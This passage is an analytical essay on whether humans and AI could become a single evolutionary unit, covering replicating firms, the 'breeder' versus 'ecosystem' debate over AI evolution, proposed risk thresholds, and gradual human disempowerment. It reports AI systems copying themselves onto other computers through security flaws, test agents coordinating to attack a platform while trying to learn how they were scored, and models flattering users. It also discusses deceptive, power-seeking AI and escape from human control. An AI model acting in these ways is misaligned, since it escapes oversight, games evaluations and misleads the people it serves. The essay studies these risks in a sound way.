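In one route, AI persists and spreads through society without reproducing. Rainey and Michael Hochberg described such a system in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). It would span the world yet work as a unit. People would design and deploy it at first, but competitive and economic pressures could also shape it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists signs of this that Rainey and Hochberg already see. AI influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education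 they can access, and people train AI that in turn changes their behavior.

This AI would improve as developers retrained it and kept what worked. It could also change which people have the most children. But it would not create a new unit, because no combination of humans and AI would have offspring. Rainey mentions a borderline case in which institutions would let people reproduce only together with a particular AI system.

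Another route begins with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve. People could form partnerships with them, much as the host cell did with the ancestor of mitochondria. If particular lineages of AI and people were reliably paired and succeeded or failed together, the partnership could become a new evolutionary unit. Because the partners' interests might conflict, they would need some form of policing or a way to choose better partners.

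In the remaining route, children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because the human and AI would reproduce as a pair as soon as a dependable rule of inheritance existed. Both this route and the previous one could end with AI and people passing into each new generation together.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper sets out how biologists could recognise a transition and does not predict one.

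### Firms that could copy themselves

Rainey thinks businesses might offer a more immediate route to humans and AI becoming one evolutionary unit. Businesses vary and compete, but they seldom produce new businesses like themselves, because a firm's knowledge is scattered among its staff. If a firm stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in portable AI, someone could copy that AI to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The new firm would resemble the old one. Competition would then favour firms that produced the most successful descendants, and those firms would probably hire and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

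In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt develops a similar idea by imagining organisations in which people and AI agents work together as colleagues. An ordinary firm is expensive to reproduce because it has to train people and rebuild its structure, whereas AI agents can copy what they have learned. Political and religious organisations might reproduce in the same way. The analysis is theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary.

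Some firms already come close. McDonald's has used manuals and training to get more than 40,000 restaurants to follow much the same procedures. In a study of the early American car industry, the economist Steven Klepper found that leading firms produced more spin-offs, founded by former employees, and that those spin-offs tended to do better than other new firms, so something useful evidently passed from parent firm to spin-off.

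Both examples also show what could stop firms from becoming a Darwinian population. McDonald's restaurants are parts of one business, so opening another makes the company bigger without creating an independent competitor. Shareholders usually prefer this because they profit from a new branch, whereas a rival would take business from them. The car spin-offs were independent, but their founders had often left their employers after disagreements, and few employers would help departing staff take the firm's knowledge with them. Easier copying would remove a practical obstacle to reproduction, but owners would still have little reason to want independent copies of their firms.

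Even if such firms did reproduce, their employees would differ from mitochondria, which a host cell passes on to its offspring. A descendant firm would inherit its parent's AI but recruit its people from the general labour market. Employees would therefore be closer to a resource that each new firm collects than to a lineage that survives or dies out with the firm.

### Which partner would be in command

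The partner that starts a transition may not end up controlling the result. In the eukaryotic cell, the host's lineage gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the mitochondria. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Selection on the combined unit would favour whichever arrangement worked best.

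Rainey and Hochberg sketch an arrangement of this kind, in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI acts as the information centre. Hochberg says in the institute's release that a transition would not be "necessarily threatening", since earlier ones also reduced autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms of life. But the stability of the whole would be little comfort to people who want to keep their autonomy.

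The comparison with mitochondria supports only part of the warning. It shows that the founder may not end up in control, but it gives no particular reason to expect AI to take control. The nucleus gained much of its power by acquiring mitochondrial genes, and AI would not acquire human genes in any of Rainey's routes. If AI did come to direct people, it would more likely be because people had handed it decisions they could no longer check.

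Control also depends on how people and AI think together, which is separate from reproduction. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) points out that a collective can be a unit of evolution without having a mind of its own. It describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing memories and judgements so fully that person and machine form one thinking system. Nobody has established that the highest level exists, but AI can reshape a person's attention, memory and judgement at the lower levels, so people could lose control well before any merger.

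### Breeding AI or letting it run wild

Rainey's second route, in which AI itself reproduces, has attracted the most argument. Dan Hendrycks claimed in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet the basic conditions for natural selection, because they vary, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition to favour deceptive, power-seeking systems and to make companies and governments hand more decisions to AI.

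*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 article by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the standard for success and decide which systems reproduce. In "ecosystem" scenarios, systems reproduce in an open environment and whatever spreads best becomes common. Experiments with digital organisms suggest that parasites could evolve in such an ecosystem without anyone designing them, as they did in Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

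Müller and his co-authors think AI research is moving towards the ecosystem end. Their examples include the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to modify one of them, and tests the new version. AI could evolve much faster than living things, since it can pass on what it has learned and improve its own design without waiting for beneficial mutations. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, reports that Müller and his co-authors want complete and centralised human control over AI reproduction. Szathmáry warned that AI might otherwise "replace or at least dominate humans".

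In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks. They accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but note that dogs do too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to develop and release, selfish systems will tend to lose out because customers and regulators do not want them. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, as dogs bred to attack are.

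They also doubt that market competition resembles natural evolution. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes their lineages, and engineers can redesign a product from scratch. Both give selection less opportunity to build complex traits in small steps.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies the same reasoning to the newer article, arguing that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a form of breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents survive. Müller et al. had objected that breeders select farm animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control. Boudry replies that programs have far surpassed people at chess without becoming harder to control.

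Chess programs are a weak guide to AI agents because a chess program can only choose moves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. People had much less control over these agents than a breeder has over a dog, although the agents did not establish a self-reproducing population, as they would in the ecosystem scenario.

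### The July 2026 exchange and the call for thresholds

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that the possible harm is too great to wait for proof. They add that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its visible behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and exploited security weaknesses to copy themselves onto other computers. Self-copying is not yet evolution, but it is one requirement for evolution in the wild.

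Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that precaution can also do harm. For example, opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of more harmful fuels. He adds that breeders judged plants and animals by visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He regards deception by current models as imitation of human text, since a model's future does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

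That last point is too strong. Developers use people's ratings to train later models, so a habit of misleading users in ways they like could persist from one version to the next. Sharma and colleagues found that users preferred conversations with signs of disempowerment, which shows how this might happen. It would be a fault in how developers breed models, though, and better supervision could correct it.

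The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI but thinks somebody will probably release it eventually. Boudry then expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI hunting wild AI. Müller and colleagues fear that imperfect controls would select for AI that evades them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The two sides differ mainly over how near the danger is and whether defenders could keep up.

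Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure the distance between breeding and an open ecosystem. They would check whether a system can:

- create new copies or instances of itself
- pass on its memories, tools, code or instructions
- produce variation, for example by rewriting itself
- face pressures that favour some versions over others
- reach outside resources such as cloud computers.

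Rana and Singh propose that developers of powerful agents keep records of each system's ancestry, and that regulators forbid steps such as deploying copies without supervision. This is useful because it turns a dispute over metaphors into things an inspector can examine, although they do not say how much of each property would be too much.

Metaphors of species and wild animals can obscure human responsibility for software. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people design, make, own and operate robots, and so bear full responsibility for them. Bryson was objecting to treating robots as persons, but the objection also applies to these metaphors. A company whose software escapes has made an engineering mistake, and calling the software "feral" could make the mistake sound like an act of nature. Evolutionary terms are still accurate for programs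 that copy themselves with variation, and using them does not excuse whoever released the programs.

### Applying the five conditions

Firms, states, person–AI pairs and groups of AI copies differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions for a collective to become a unit of selection.

| Condition | Firms | States | Person–AI pairs | Groups of AI copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate collectives | Yes | About 195 | Possible | Few developers at present |
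| Differences that affect success | Yes | Yes | Small if suppliers are few | Yes |
| Deaths, with offspring as replacements | Many deaths, few offspring | Few of either | Only with a rule of inheritance | Yes, under human control |
| Offspring resemble parents | Weakly | Weakly | Only with a rule of inheritance | Strongly |
| Selection stronger between than within | Doubtful | No | Unknown | Likely if copies stay identical |

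Firms come closer than states to being evolutionary units. The United States alone has about six million firms with employees, and roughly half of new ones close within five years. But the firms that replace them are rarely their offspring, and staff and ideas move freely between competitors. People within a firm also compete for pay and promotion in ways that can harm it.

States are too few and too long-lived for natural selection to act on them much. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that states have very rarely died by conquest since 1945. Some do leave offspring, as when the Soviet Union broke up into 15 countries in 1991, but the new states, such as Estonia and Turkmenistan, soon became very different from one another.

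The world economy does not qualify as an evolutionary unit because there is only one. Richard Dawkins made this objection in 1982 to the idea that the Earth's living things form a single self-regulating organism, arguing that such an organism could have evolved only if there had been rival planets. A single global AI system could likewise become extremely powerful, but selection could not adapt it as a whole because it would have no competitors.

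Person–AI pairs could meet several of the conditions for becoming one evolutionary unit, but only if families passed on their AI and the differences between families lasted. In practice, most people use models from a handful of companies and switch whenever a better one appears.

Groups of identical AI copies fit the conditions better than any union that includes people. Copies of one model are alike, as cells in a clone are, while models from different developers differ. Developers also retire old models and build new ones from what worked. But AI does not reproduce outside human control. If it did, the first new evolutionary unit might consist entirely of AI, with people as part of its environment. Even then, the copies would not cooperate simply because they were identical. Relatedness limits conflict in a body because selection has acted on cells over many generations, and AI has no such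 history.

### Disempowerment without a transition

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on any of these conditions. Companies can replace people because it saves money, and rivals can copy them without any organisation dying or leaving offspring. Suppose 1% of firms give a task to AI and profit from it. Every year, each of the other firms looks at one firm chosen at random and copies it if it uses AI. The share of firms using AI nearly doubles each year at first, reaches 47% after six years and passes 70% in the seventh. If the share grew through selection instead, with a 10% advantage for firms using AI, it would take 48 rounds to reach half.

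States imitate one another too. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, its new government studied Western armies, schools and constitutions, and introduced conscription in 1873. Japan changed because its leaders feared what stronger states could do. Such imitation spread mass armies, which made governments depend more on ordinary men. If AI-run armies and offices prove more effective, the same process could spread institutions that depend less on people.

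Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition does not always make things worse for people. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. But a crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas customers of a firm that replaces its staff with AI get a lower price, and any loss of human influence falls on everybody. Buyers are therefore much less likely to punish disempowerment than crashes, so most of the restraint would have to come from law.

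The same gap limits what domestication can guarantee. An AI system could obey its owner perfectly, never copy itself and stay below every threshold that Rana and Singh propose, and still make its owner's employees unnecessary. Controlling how AI reproduces protects people against AI that has escaped, but it does little for people whose employers and governments no longer need them.

Under the test for counterparts, selection among biological collectives partly matches the way firms and states change. In both cases the components can lose control over what the whole does, but the causes differ. Biological collectives changed because some left more offspring than others, while firms and states change mainly by growing, copying and making decisions. If organisations began to reproduce as Rainey and Schönfeldt suggest, the causes would match too.

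If humans lost control to AI without an evolutionary transition, they would be better off in one respect, because they would probably keep trying to regain it. Selection on insect colonies has left most honeybee workers with no inclination to breed while their queen is alive, but nothing comparable is removing people's wish to govern themselves. However, people would also lack the security of mitochondria, which a cell must maintain to survive.
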